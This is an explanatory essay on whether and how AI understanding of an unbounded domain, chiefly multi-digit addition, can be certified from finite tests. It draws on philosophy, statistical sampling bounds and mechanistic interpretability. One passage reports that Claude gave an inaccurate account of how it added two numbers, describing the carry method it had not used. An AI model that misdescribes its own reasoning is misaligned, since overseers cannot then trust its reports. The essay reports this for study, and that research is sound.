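# Certifying that an AI system understands an unbounded domain without testing every case

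## Why a finite test cannot settle an unbounded domain by itself

An unbounded domain is a subject with no largest case or no complete list of questions. Addition of whole numbers is unbounded because there is always a longer sum. Programming languages, medicine and law are unbounded in a looser sense, since nobody could list every program, patient or dispute that might come up. Developers, regulators and users want to know whether an AI system understands such a subject, but they can collect only a finite number of answers. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose judging understanding by how well a system answers questions. They point out that only asking every question gives certainty, because a system that has done well so far might give ridiculous answers to all the questions nobody asked.

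Addition makes a good test case because the right answer is never in dispute and the rule is short. You line up the numbers and, starting with the units, add the two digits in each column plus any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. The rule is the same however long the numbers are.

### Performance and competence

A system's performance is how well it did on the questions it was given, while its competence is how well equipped it is to answer questions across the whole domain. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, someone who knows how to add will still occasionally forget a carry, which is a failure of performance, not competence. If this happens in one column out of a thousand, independently each time, the chance of getting an N-column sum right is 0.999 to the power N, which is about 90% for a hundred columns and 37% for a thousand.

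Evaluators should worry about the opposite case, in which a system gets full marks without competence. For example, a test might consist of fifty sums, each adding two two-digit numbers with a total under 100. A lookup table, which stores every answer and computes none, would get full marks, since 8,100 entries cover every pair of two-digit numbers. The standard column procedure would too, and so would a shortcut that carries into a column only when the two digits in the column to its right add up to ten or more. But given 368 + 235, the shortcut returns 503 instead of 603, because the tens digits add up to 9 and it ignores the carry from the units when deciding whether to carry into the hundreds. With random digits, this error occurs in about one column in twenty, so a system using the shortcut would get most twenty-digit sums wrong.

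Trained models behave in ways that neither pure memory nor the column-addition procedure easily explains. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 50,000 sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It scored 94% on new sums of that size. There are roughly 10^30 pairs of such numbers, so it can have seen very few of the test sums in training. It scored 0.1% on numbers one or two digits longer, and zero on those three or four digits longer. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, handling a longer numeral and adding it, and that their experiments do not fully separate them.

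In a second experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, an explicit column-by-column rule and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record of the steps. A correct total is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the rule it was given, though errors in the written steps don't establish what the network computed internally. Barman and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general algorithm.

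Larger models have shown the same pattern at greater lengths. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave addition problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without calculators or other tools. The models were nearly perfect on short numbers, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. A constant rate of independent slips would produce a gentler decline, like the one in the dropped-carry example, and the researchers could reject that explanation for every model and task they studied. They leave open what causes the collapse. Newer models may stay accurate on longer numbers, but wherever the collapse comes, an evaluator who tests only shorter numbers will miss it.

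### Why a short exam is enough for a child

Schools certify that children can add after testing them on a page or two of sums, and hardly anyone objects. That is far too few questions to establish the ability statistically. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that high confidence from random questions alone can take thousands of them, more than any school test could hold. They also note that exams often ask pupils to explain their answers, which shows the examiner the method as well as the result.

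What teachers already know about children probably fills most of the remaining gap. They know that a child has not memorised the answers to ten thousand sums, and they know which method the class learned and in what order. They also know that children who get sums wrong tend to make one of a few familiar mistakes, which is why a short, well-chosen set of questions can reveal so much. Without this knowledge, which isn't on the exam paper, a page of correct sums would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

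Little of that knowledge carries over to a neural network. A child learns to add from the units upward, because carries travel in that direction. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, learn the leading digit first when trained on addition and work down to the units. A teacher who sees the right thousands digit in a sum with several carries can reasonably infer that the pupil can add the lower columns. That inference fails for a half-trained transformer, which can get the thousands digit right before it has learned the lower columns.

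### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that finite evidence leaves the rule open comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who drew it in 1982 from the later writings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, *quus*:

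x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. Kripke grants that it is wild to suggest the person meant quus, but he argues that if the suggestion is false, some fact must make it false, and the person's past answers contain no such fact.

The threshold of 57 is arbitrary. If M is the largest number in a finite list of correct sums, then for every whole number k above M, the function that gives x + y when x and y are both below k, and 5 otherwise, agrees with addition on the entire list. There are infinitely many such functions, and testing larger numbers eliminates only finitely many of them. Kripke argues similarly against the view that a person's dispositions to answer determine what they mean. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) recounts how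 he redefines the rival function so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add.

Kripke's question differs from an evaluator's, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is asking what could make it true that a person means plus, not how an observer might find out. The sceptic even grants perfect memory and flawless calculation. An evaluator has the more modest problem of finding out which function a network computes, since a network with fixed weights, run in a fixed way, does compute some function. The evaluator can therefore use considerations that Kripke rejects. He denies, for instance, that the simplicity of addition could constitute the fact that someone means it. Simplicity might still be decent evidence about what a system will do next, if there is some reason to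 think training produces simple functions. The collapse just past 15 digits suggests that evaluators should not assume it does.

Barman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from quus, that we have reason to expect models not to have learned rules from finite use. This doesn't seem to follow. The quus argument shows that a system with a good record could still fail later, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Children also learn to add from finitely many examples. The collapse that Barman and colleagues measured is an experimental finding and doesn't depend on Kripke's argument.

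Their argument about Kripke's solution is stronger. Kripke answers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that a community may say a speaker means addition once her answers agree with its own in enough cases. This fairly describes what a school does. But the speaker goes on living among people who will correct her, whereas a model under test, as Barman and colleagues observe, is checked against an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases.

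### Agarwal's impossibility argument

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) quantifies what a finite test misses. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, but its reasoning would apply to any property that must hold over a whole domain.

Its central example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system is acceptable if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore acceptable and one with θ = 0.06 is not, yet they give the same answers everywhere except between 0.04 and 0.06.

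Suppose a verifier makes n queries. They cut the interval into n + 1 pieces whose widths add up to 1, so at least one piece has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more, with no query inside it. Suppose also that the line between acceptable and unacceptable runs through the middle of that piece. Systems with θ inside the piece answer every query identically, whichever side of the line they are on. A verifier that never approves a bad system must therefore reject all of them, including acceptable systems over a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, if the nine queries are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the line is at 0.05, the verifier rejects every acceptable system with θ above zero.

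Agarwal combines this with results about computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. For ordinary feedforward networks the corresponding problem is NP-hard, so no method is fast in all cases unless P = NP. The paper concludes that no verification procedure can be sound (it never approves a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time) all at once. A procedure can have any two of these properties. For example, one that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

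The statistical half of this argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. The unlucky position of the line is chosen after the queries, but in the example the verifier knows that the line is at 0.05 and can ask about x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means that it is 0.05 or more, so one query is enough unless θ is exactly 0.05. A verifier can also locate θ to within 1/1,024 with ten queries by using each answer to halve the remaining interval, whereas ten queries fixed in advance leave a gap of at least 1/11.

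A single answer can settle many cases here because the verifier knows that the system's output switches only once, from 0 to 1, as x increases. An output of 1 at x = 0.05 therefore means the output is 1 at every larger x. If the system could compute any function, that answer would not determine the output at x = 0.051, which is the problem quus raises.

The proof also assumes a verifier that sees only answers. A verifier that could read the parameter θ would only need to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's experiment relies on this kind of access. It checks whether a small trained network with 32 hidden units outputs at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The checking method, interval bound propagation, passes whole ranges of inputs through the weights, layer by layer, and computes a guaranteed lower limit on the output. It certified a region covering 49% of the square without sampling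 any of the region's infinitely many points. It could not reach a verdict for regions covering 64% or more.

The results about computation concern procedures that must work for every system, so they don't rule out a proof about a particular one. Agarwal's introduction mentions a sorting algorithm that people accept because they can prove it correct for every list. A program for column addition is no harder to prove correct. Two digits and a carry of 1 add up to at most 19, so the carry never exceeds 1, and if the columns so far are right, the next one is too.

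Neural networks are harder to verify, but it is sometimes possible. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how researchers formally verified safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, even though the general problem is NP-complete. They add that such methods become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, so the obstacle for large language models is practical but serious. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite precision, and that the paper's contribution is to combine well-established ingredients.

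### The missing assumption

It is hard to dispute that a verifier that sees finitely many answers, and knows nothing else about the system, cannot certify it on the rest of an unbounded domain. Levy and Perl say much the same about performance on any finite test set. They instead certify something weaker, an upper limit on how often the system fails within a stated range of inputs, and even that limit depends on how the test inputs were sampled.

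Any certificate, meaning a conclusion about untested cases together with its evidence, needs an assumption of this kind. In the threshold example, the assumption was that the output switches only once. With a random sample, the evaluator assumes that later questions will come from the same source as the test questions. An evaluator who reads a network's weights still assumes that people will run those same weights. More test questions can make an assumption more or less plausible, but they never remove the need for one. A teacher marking a page of sums can leave her assumption unstated because long experience with children supports it. Someone certifying a trained network has to state the assumption and find separate support for it.

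## What would count as sufficient understanding

Two evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system understands addition. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that many disputes about AI understanding come less from the evidence than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. Anyone certifying that a system understands a domain therefore has to say what they mean by understanding. Recent work offers three definitions precise enough to apply to addition. One is based on the system's answers, another on the procedure that produces them, and the third on the system's internal model of the subject.

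### A passing grade and no ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham start from the observation that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. Even "arithmetic" is too vague, because we expect more of a Fields medallist than of a fifteen-year-old. They therefore define a domain by four things:

- a set of questions;
- a probability distribution over them, which fixes how likely each question is to come up;
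- a set of possible answers, always including "I don't know";
- a scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a mark from 0 to 1.

A system understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0) to a randomly drawn question is negligible, for example below one in a thousand. The second condition is needed because a high average can hide ridiculous answers. A system that answered 95% of medical questions perfectly and recommended poison in the rest would average 0.95, but nobody would say it understood medicine.

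Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit on ridiculous answers by choosing how many questions a competent system should usually get through without giving one. If it should have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the limit *r* must satisfy (1 − *r*)^100 ≥ 0.95, so *r* can be at most about one in 2,000.

The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It deserves little or no credit as a reply to 1 + 1, but a high mark as a reply to whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science, because there it is the right response. An evaluator could build a scope entirely out of facts that a system cannot know, such as events after its training ended, to test whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

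If understanding required never giving a ridiculous answer, no random sample could show that a system understands. Suppose a system gives a ridiculous answer to one question in a trillion. A million random questions would miss the flaw 99.9999% of the time, and the results would then look the same as a flawless system's. However many questions the evaluator asks, a system could have a failure rate too low for them to detect reliably. Leyton-Brown and Shoham add that we don't hold people to this standard either, since we accept that someone who understands a subject will occasionally lapse.

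The verdict depends heavily on the scoring function. The person who drops one carry in a thousand columns, for example, gets about 10% of hundred-column sums wrong. If every wrong total scores 0, this person gives ridiculous answers about 200 times as often as allowed and does not count as understanding addition. If a total with one wrong digit scores 0.5, they average 0.95 and pass. The second verdict seems right, but the evaluator has to allow for such slips when writing the scoring function.

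The distribution matters even more. Leyton-Brown and Shoham let it reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are, and these criteria can favour different questions. A shop's accounts rarely contain a number with more than ten digits, whereas cryptographic software routinely adds numbers with hundreds of digits.

An unbounded domain adds a difficulty that no choice of distribution removes. Probabilities add up to 1, so the evaluator can't make all whole numbers equally likely, and under any distribution the sums beyond some length have a total probability of less than one in 2,000. A system could give ridiculous answers to all of these infinitely many sums and still meet both conditions. Passing therefore means being competent on the questions that the evaluator's distribution makes likely. That may be all a user needs, but it falls short of being able to add numbers of any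 length.

### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a standard that needs no distribution. It compares how many different things a system can do with how long a description of the system has to be:

intelligence density = log N / C

C is the number of bits needed to specify the system, including its program and any stored data. N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you describe the other more briefly. Rephrasing a single answer therefore doesn't increase N, and neither does producing a sequence in which each item determines the next, as a pseudo-random number generator does.

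Choi says a system *knows* a domain if N grows without limit as the domain gets larger while C stays fixed, so the density also grows without limit. Choi reserves "understanding" for the ability to build or modify such a system, and leaves it to later work. Knowing is still relevant to someone evaluating a system's addition, because the definition is meant to distinguish systems that compute answers from systems that store them.

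A multiplication table for single digits has 100 products and takes up about 700 bits. Since log₂ 100 is 6.6, its density is roughly 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries and takes up about 140,000 bits, but log₂ N only doubles, so the density drops to about 0.0001. Long multiplication needs the single-digit table and, by Choi's estimate, another 100 bits of rules for carrying and place value, and it works for numbers of any length. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is 6.6n/800, or about 0.8 at 100 digits and 8 at 1,000.

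Choi places an electronic adder between the two. An n-bit adder can be built as a chain of small identical units, each of which adds two bits and a carry. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles the number of units, so C grows in proportion to log N.

| System | C | log₂ N | Density as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table for n-digit numbers | about 10^(2n) entries | 6.6n | falls towards 0 |
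| n-bit adder circuit | proportional to n | 2n | stays constant |
| Written multiplication | about 800 bits | 6.6n | grows without limit |

Choi concludes that the adder computes sums without knowing addition, even though it agrees with the written procedure on every number that fits. This verdict is less secure than the other two. The circuit is so repetitive that "a chain of n of these units" describes it fully, and writing down n takes only about log n bits. Measured that way, C grows much more slowly than log N, so the density of adders does grow without limit. Choi accepts that C depends on the level of description and points out that rescaling it by a constant factor would make no difference, but the shorter description changes C by more than a constant factor. On either measure, any one adder, such as a 64-bit one, still has a largest number it can handle and so does not know addition.

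A more serious gap is that the formula does not measure whether the outputs are correct. Someone who adds without carrying will say that 368 + 235 is 593. This short fixed rule keeps producing new wrong answers for numbers of every length, so the person's density grows without limit. Choi accepts this, calling such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, and concedes that even a source of pure randomness technically qualifies.

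The obvious repair is to count only correct outputs in N. A function that returned x + y + 1 for large numbers would pass Choi's original test but fail the repaired one. Kripke's quus fails both versions, because it returns 5 for every large sum and N stops growing.

Even with this repair, no finite set of observations can show that N grows without limit, because the system might fail at the next length. As a practical substitute, Choi suggests picking a case too large for the system to have stored the answer, and checking whether the system gets from each step to the next by a short, regular rule. This is sensible, but it requires evidence about the steps as well as the answers. The evaluator also has to assume that the rule still holds for longer numbers.

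### Understanding as a model of the domain

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose that people have a concept of understanding because it helps them decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. They call this the Proxy Hypothesis. We want to know whether someone has robust competence, meaning that they will succeed reliably in varied and unfamiliar situations. But we usually see only a little of their past performance, mostly in routine conditions, so we look for something easier to check. For example, we ask a mechanic why the engine overheated, or what would happen if the thermostat stuck, and a good answer makes us more willing to hand over the car.

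On Queloz and Beckmann's account, we are checking for a mental model, an internal representation that preserves the relations between the parts of a domain. Such a model makes new data less surprising, and you don't have to store what you can predict. They express this by adding L(M), the number of bits needed to store the model, to L(D|M), the number needed to store the data once you have the model. The model compresses the data if this total is smaller than the number of bits needed to store the data directly. For example, someone who knows the column rule for addition can discard the answers from a list of a million correct sums, because they can work them out again.

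Compression alone is not enough for understanding, because it can exploit the wrong structure. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a stenographer. Kepler's laws condensed Tycho Brahe's planetary observations by capturing how planets move. A stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand also saves space, but learns only about the notation. Similarly, a program could shrink the list of sums by exploiting repeated strings of digits and still be unable to add.

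Since nobody can observe a mental model directly, Queloz and Beckmann list five signs that someone has one. The person can explain the subject concisely from its principles, predict new data, solve unfamiliar hard cases, and say what would happen if conditions were different. Their mistakes also follow a pattern, as children's mistakes in arithmetic tend to. These signs are fallible, but they work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without having the model.

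In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that abilities which usually go together in people can depend on separate mechanisms in a language model. Researchers who traced how Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59 found that one pathway estimated the total at around 92 while another worked out that the last digit was 5, which together give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

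A system can also have a model of the domain without showing the signs of understanding. People who understand something face pressure to explain it simply, because others want to be convinced and taught. A network trained only to predict accurately faces no such pressure, so it might develop what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which allows good predictions but is too complicated to communicate.

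A model's failures are also ambiguous evidence of what it understands. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan and found that it handled forced detours badly. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later extracted a faithful map from the network's internal activity and traced the errors to the mechanism that located the taxi on that map.

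Queloz and Beckmann therefore judge a machine's understanding by its internal mechanisms. They say a language model understands a task if its outputs come from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the domain well enough to give reliable answers. The case at hand must activate these mechanisms correctly, and they must control the output. Several mechanisms can be sound together even if none would be on its own, so Claude's use of two pathways for addition doesn't automatically rule out understanding. The *depth* of the understanding is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and its *hold* is how reliably the circuitry governs what the model does.

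Understanding is a matter of degree, and the same model may rank differently from one task to the next. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguished a grasp of concepts, of facts and of general principles. For addition, these levels might correspond to recognising a numeral, recalling that 7 + 5 is 12, and having a procedure for any sum. Beckmann and Queloz also stressed that principled mechanisms coexist with crude shortcuts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly describes deep networks' competence as often split into fragments that are reliable only locally. Neither account sets a threshold for sufficient understanding, so an evaluator who adopts one still has to decide how deep and how reliable the understanding must be for the purpose.

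### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle would reject all three definitions. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person gives fluent answers to questions passed in from outside without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided and presents Searle's argument alongside Stevan Harnad's comparison with trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Adding an internal model of the domain would presumably not change Searle's mind, since the person in the room could follow rules that implement the model too.

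A common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) agrees that Searle's conclusion about the whole system doesn't follow, but takes his argument as a challenge to explain how a system could understand when the part manipulating the symbols does not.

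Choi responds that the rulebook must contain procedures for arithmetic, because people could ask the room, in Chinese, to add numbers of any size, and a finite book can't list every answer. These procedures must work even for sums the book's author never considered. This is a good point about what the book contains, but Searle could accept it, because he supposed from the start that the person was running a program. Choi acknowledges that the paper offers a competing frame and does not refute Searle on his own terms.

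Leyton-Brown and Shoham follow Charles Sanders Peirce's pragmatist maxim that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of it. On this view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, they do not differ in any practical way that the word "understanding" could describe. For certification, this seems a good enough reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so even someone convinced by his argument should expect its next answer to be right. Whether anything in the room grasps meaning could matter for other reasons.

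Leyton-Brown and Shoham claim that probing a system's internal state tells us nothing useful beyond its observed competence in answering questions. That would be true if we had seen its answer to every question. After a finite test, two systems with identical records may behave differently on the next question, and their inner workings are evidence about which will get it right, so a pragmatist has reason to examine them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham come close to granting this when they give a system credit for explaining its method, on the grounds that the method covers questions nobody asked.

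### A system that adds perfectly up to 100 digits

Suppose a system correctly adds every pair of numbers with up to 100 digits but gets all longer sums wrong, leaving aside how anyone could know this.

For Leyton-Brown and Shoham, whether a system passes depends on how the evaluator draws the questions. Suppose both numbers in a sum have the same length, and each length is half as likely as the length one digit shorter. Numbers of more than 100 digits, which the system adds incorrectly, then come up less than once in 10^30 draws, and the system passes. If the evaluator instead draws lengths evenly from 1 to 200, the system gets half the sums wrong. With wrong totals scoring 0, it averages 0.5 and fails both for its low average and for its ridiculous answers. If it said "I don't know" to the longer sums and the evaluator gave that reply half marks, it would average 0.75 with no ridiculous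 answers, and would pass.

On Choi's definition, with N restricted to correct outputs, the system appears not to know addition, because N stops growing at 100 digits. However, Choi does not count working space as part of the system. Someone who multiplies reliably on paper may fail without it, though they still know the same rules. Similarly, a system that applies the column procedure but has room for only 100 columns knows addition, while a circuit built for 100 digits does not, even though the two could give identical answers to every sum. An evaluator could try providing more space, for instance by letting a language model write out its intermediate steps. If the system could then add longer numbers, lack of space would explain at least part of the original limit.

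On Queloz and Beckmann's account, the verdict also depends on the cause of the failure. The system might have a general rule for adding a column but misalign the digits in long numbers, much as the taxi network had a correct map but failed to track its position on it. Its understanding would then be deep, but its hold would fail at 100 digits. Or it might have a separate mechanism for each of the 100 positions and no general rule. Its understanding would then be shallow, though its hold would be firm within that range. The errors might help distinguish the two cases, since correct digits shifted by one place would suggest misaligned columns.

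The difference matters to a developer who wants to extend the system, though someone who never needs to add longer numbers can ignore it. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that further training may be enough to bring existing circuitry under better control, whereas a system without the general rule would still have to learn it.

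## Random sampling and what a run of correct answers supports

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's two conditions, a high enough average and almost no ridiculous answers, apply to the whole scope, but an evaluator sees only a sample of the answers. Their method for dealing with this works much like an opinion poll. The evaluator picks questions at random, scores the answers, and works out how much the whole scope could plausibly differ from the sample.

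### The testing procedure

Before starting, the evaluator chooses the number of questions, n, and the highest error rate they will tolerate in the test itself, δ (typically 0.05). They then draw n questions independently from the scope's probability distribution and record the average score and the fraction of ridiculous answers.

Neither figure will exactly match its true value over the scope, so the procedure puts limits around each. It does this with relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

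d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

If the sample figure is x, the upper limit U(x, n, δ) is the largest y for which d(x, y) is no more than ln(1/δ)/n, and the lower limit L(x, n, δ) is the smallest. The true value lies above U in at most a fraction δ of tests, and the same goes for values below L. Asking more questions brings both limits closer to x. There are three possible verdicts:

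- The system passes if L for its average score is at least the passing grade and U for its ridiculous answers is no higher than the permitted rate.
- It fails if U for its average score is below the passing grade, or L for its ridiculous answers is above the permitted rate, with δ/2 in place of δ.
- Otherwise the test is undecided, and the evaluator needs a larger sample.

A competent system could fail wrongly in two ways, so each gets half the error allowance. An incompetent system violates at least one condition and can pass only if the test of that condition misses the violation, which happens with probability at most δ.

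The average score is the easy part to certify. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the lower limit on its true average is 0.81, well above a passing grade of 0.7. With the same average on ten questions, the lower limit would be only 0.55.

Showing that ridiculous answers are rare enough takes far more questions. In the earlier example of a run of 100 questions, their permitted rate was about 0.0005. When a sample of n questions contains no ridiculous answers, the upper limit on their rate simplifies to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, the limit is 0.003, six times the permitted rate, and it takes about 5,800 to bring it down to that rate. The test therefore needs about 58 such questions for each question the system should get through, so trusting the system with 1,000 questions would take about 58,000.

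A single ridiculous answer in 10,000 raises the relative-entropy upper limit to about 0.00057, which leaves the verdict undecided. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which works directly from the binomial distribution, would put the limit at 0.00047, and the system would pass. However, that interval applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, while the relative-entropy limits also work for partial marks. It takes fewer answers to fail a clearly bad system. If 1% of 1,000 answers are ridiculous, the lower limit is 0.0037 and the system fails.

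The number of clean answers needed depends heavily on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler, but its margin does not narrow when the rate being estimated is close to zero. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that reaching the same conclusion with it would take over ten million clean answers. The standard form of the inequality requires about half that, which is still a thousand times more than necessary.

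Using a margin of error based on the normal distribution is a more dangerous mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this margin shrinks to zero as a score approaches 0% or 100%, wrongly suggesting certainty. If a system got full marks on the test of fifty two-digit sums described earlier, the margin would be zero, but the formula for a clean run gives an upper limit of 5.8% on its error rate.

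Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is to use 1,000 questions to measure the average score and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. They estimate that human grading costs $5 to $50 per answer. At $10 per answer, a test of 10,000 questions costs $100,000, and the developer has to pay again after retraining the model or revising the questions. Addition doesn't need human grading because a few lines of code can mark a million sums. In other subjects, evaluators can save money by using another model as the grader, but then they have to allow for its mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a statistical method for certifying a model with an imperfect grader, using human-labelled examples for calibration. Any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate, and the paper warns against relying too heavily on such certificates when the stakes are high.

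### What the 5% refers to

The required sample size doesn't depend on how many questions the scope contains. If a system gives ridiculous answers to a fraction r of questions, weighted by how likely each is to be drawn, the chance that n independent draws miss them all is (1 − r)^n. A scope of 8,100 sums therefore needs the same sample size as an infinite one, although an evaluator could reasonably test all 8,100.

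Leyton-Brown and Shoham's theorem states that a verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, their proof shows that an incompetent system passes at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a system that has passed has at least a 95% chance of understanding the domain, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested systems are competent. Suppose a laboratory gives the 5,800-question test to 1,000 systems, of which ten never give ridiculous answers and 990 do so at just above the permitted rate. The ten good systems pass, but so do about 50 of the others, so only about one pass in six is right.

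The 5% also applies only to a single test whose length the evaluator fixed in advance. A developer who tests 20 versions of an incompetent model has up to a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them pass. An evaluator who gets an undecided verdict and keeps adding questions also gives the system more chances to pass by luck. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, evaluators would have to divide that 5% among all the tests they might run.

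### A system that fails above 100 digits

Suppose an evaluator draws the length of the numbers from a geometric distribution with a mean of ten digits, so that each digit has a one in ten chance of being the last. The chance of a length above 100 digits is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. A system that gets every sum of these longer numbers wrong would still have a 77% chance of answering 10,000 random questions without an error. The system would be wrong about all but finitely many sums, but its certificate would be correct, because an error rate of 0.000027 is well below the permitted rate and so meets the definition.

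Drawing longer numbers only raises the length at which failures can go undetected. With a mean of 100 digits, more than a third of the questions have over 100 digits, and this system quickly fails. But a system that fails only above 1,000 digits errs with a probability of about 0.00004 per question and has a 65% chance of making no errors in the test. The evaluator could use a distribution with a much heavier tail, in which the chance of exceeding k digits is 1/(k + 1). A test of 10,000 questions would then probably include a number with more than 10,000 digits. Even so, a system that failed on everything above 2,000 digits would meet the definition, and every distribution has some length for which this is true.

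An evaluator who cares about particular lengths can sample each one separately. Certifying every length from 1 to 200, with a 5% error rate overall, takes about 16,000 correctly answered sums per length, or 3.2 million in total. Automatic marking makes this feasible, but length 201 remains untested. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) cautions that stratified samples like this need their own calculations, because the usual exact limits assume independent draws from a single distribution.

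Random questions can also miss failures at lengths they cover well. The shortcut described earlier, which looks only one column back to decide whether to carry, gets most twenty-digit sums wrong, so a random test exposes it at once. A system that looks six columns back errs only when a carry has to pass through at least six consecutive columns that each add up to 9. That happens in about six in a million random twenty-digit sums, so the system has a 94% chance of getting 10,000 of them all right, even though it would answer 9,999,999 + 1 with 0.

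### Related questions and different users

Test questions built from the same template may not be independent draws. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 templates and fills each with 100 different sets of names and numbers, making 10,000 questions. If the system handles every version of a template in the same way, the test contains only 100 independent draws. If the system makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent draws would support.

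One remedy is to generate the questions with a program that guarantees independence. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. The evaluator represents the subject as a graph whose nodes are concepts or questions and whose edges are the relations between them. The program repeatedly draws a random part of the graph and turns it into a prompt. This makes the distribution of questions explicit, so others can inspect it and disagree with it, but someone still has to choose it.

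The distribution of test questions also has to match what people will ask. A user whose software adds 1 to a counter will meet sums like 9,999,999 + 1 far more often than random sampling would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

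If users are never more than ten times as likely to ask a given question as the evaluator was, their rate of ridiculous answers is at most ten times the rate over the evaluator's distribution. Without some such limit, the certificate gives them no guarantee. Changes to the system matter too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies the models that check other models' outputs for safety, assumes that the weights, decoding method, system prompt and distribution of prompts all stay the same after certification. If a developer later edits the system prompt, the certificate no longer applies.

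### Certificates for language models

Researchers have begun to issue certificates of this kind for language models, mostly about safety. They usually draw independent prompts, count the acceptable responses, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is the strongest guarantee possible for deployed systems, because methods that analyse a network's weights don't scale and developers often keep the weights secret. They also describe earlier work that certified reading comprehension in general knowledge and medicine, which is closer to certifying understanding.

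Many of the published bounds certify that a system fails often. Using *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. They also found that Qwen-VL, which interprets images, gives unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. *BEAVER* (2025) combines guaranteed bounds for individual prompts with random sampling of the prompts. It reports with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test are risky. Small samples can reveal failures this common, but certifying that a model almost never fails takes thousands of responses without a failure, as in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure.

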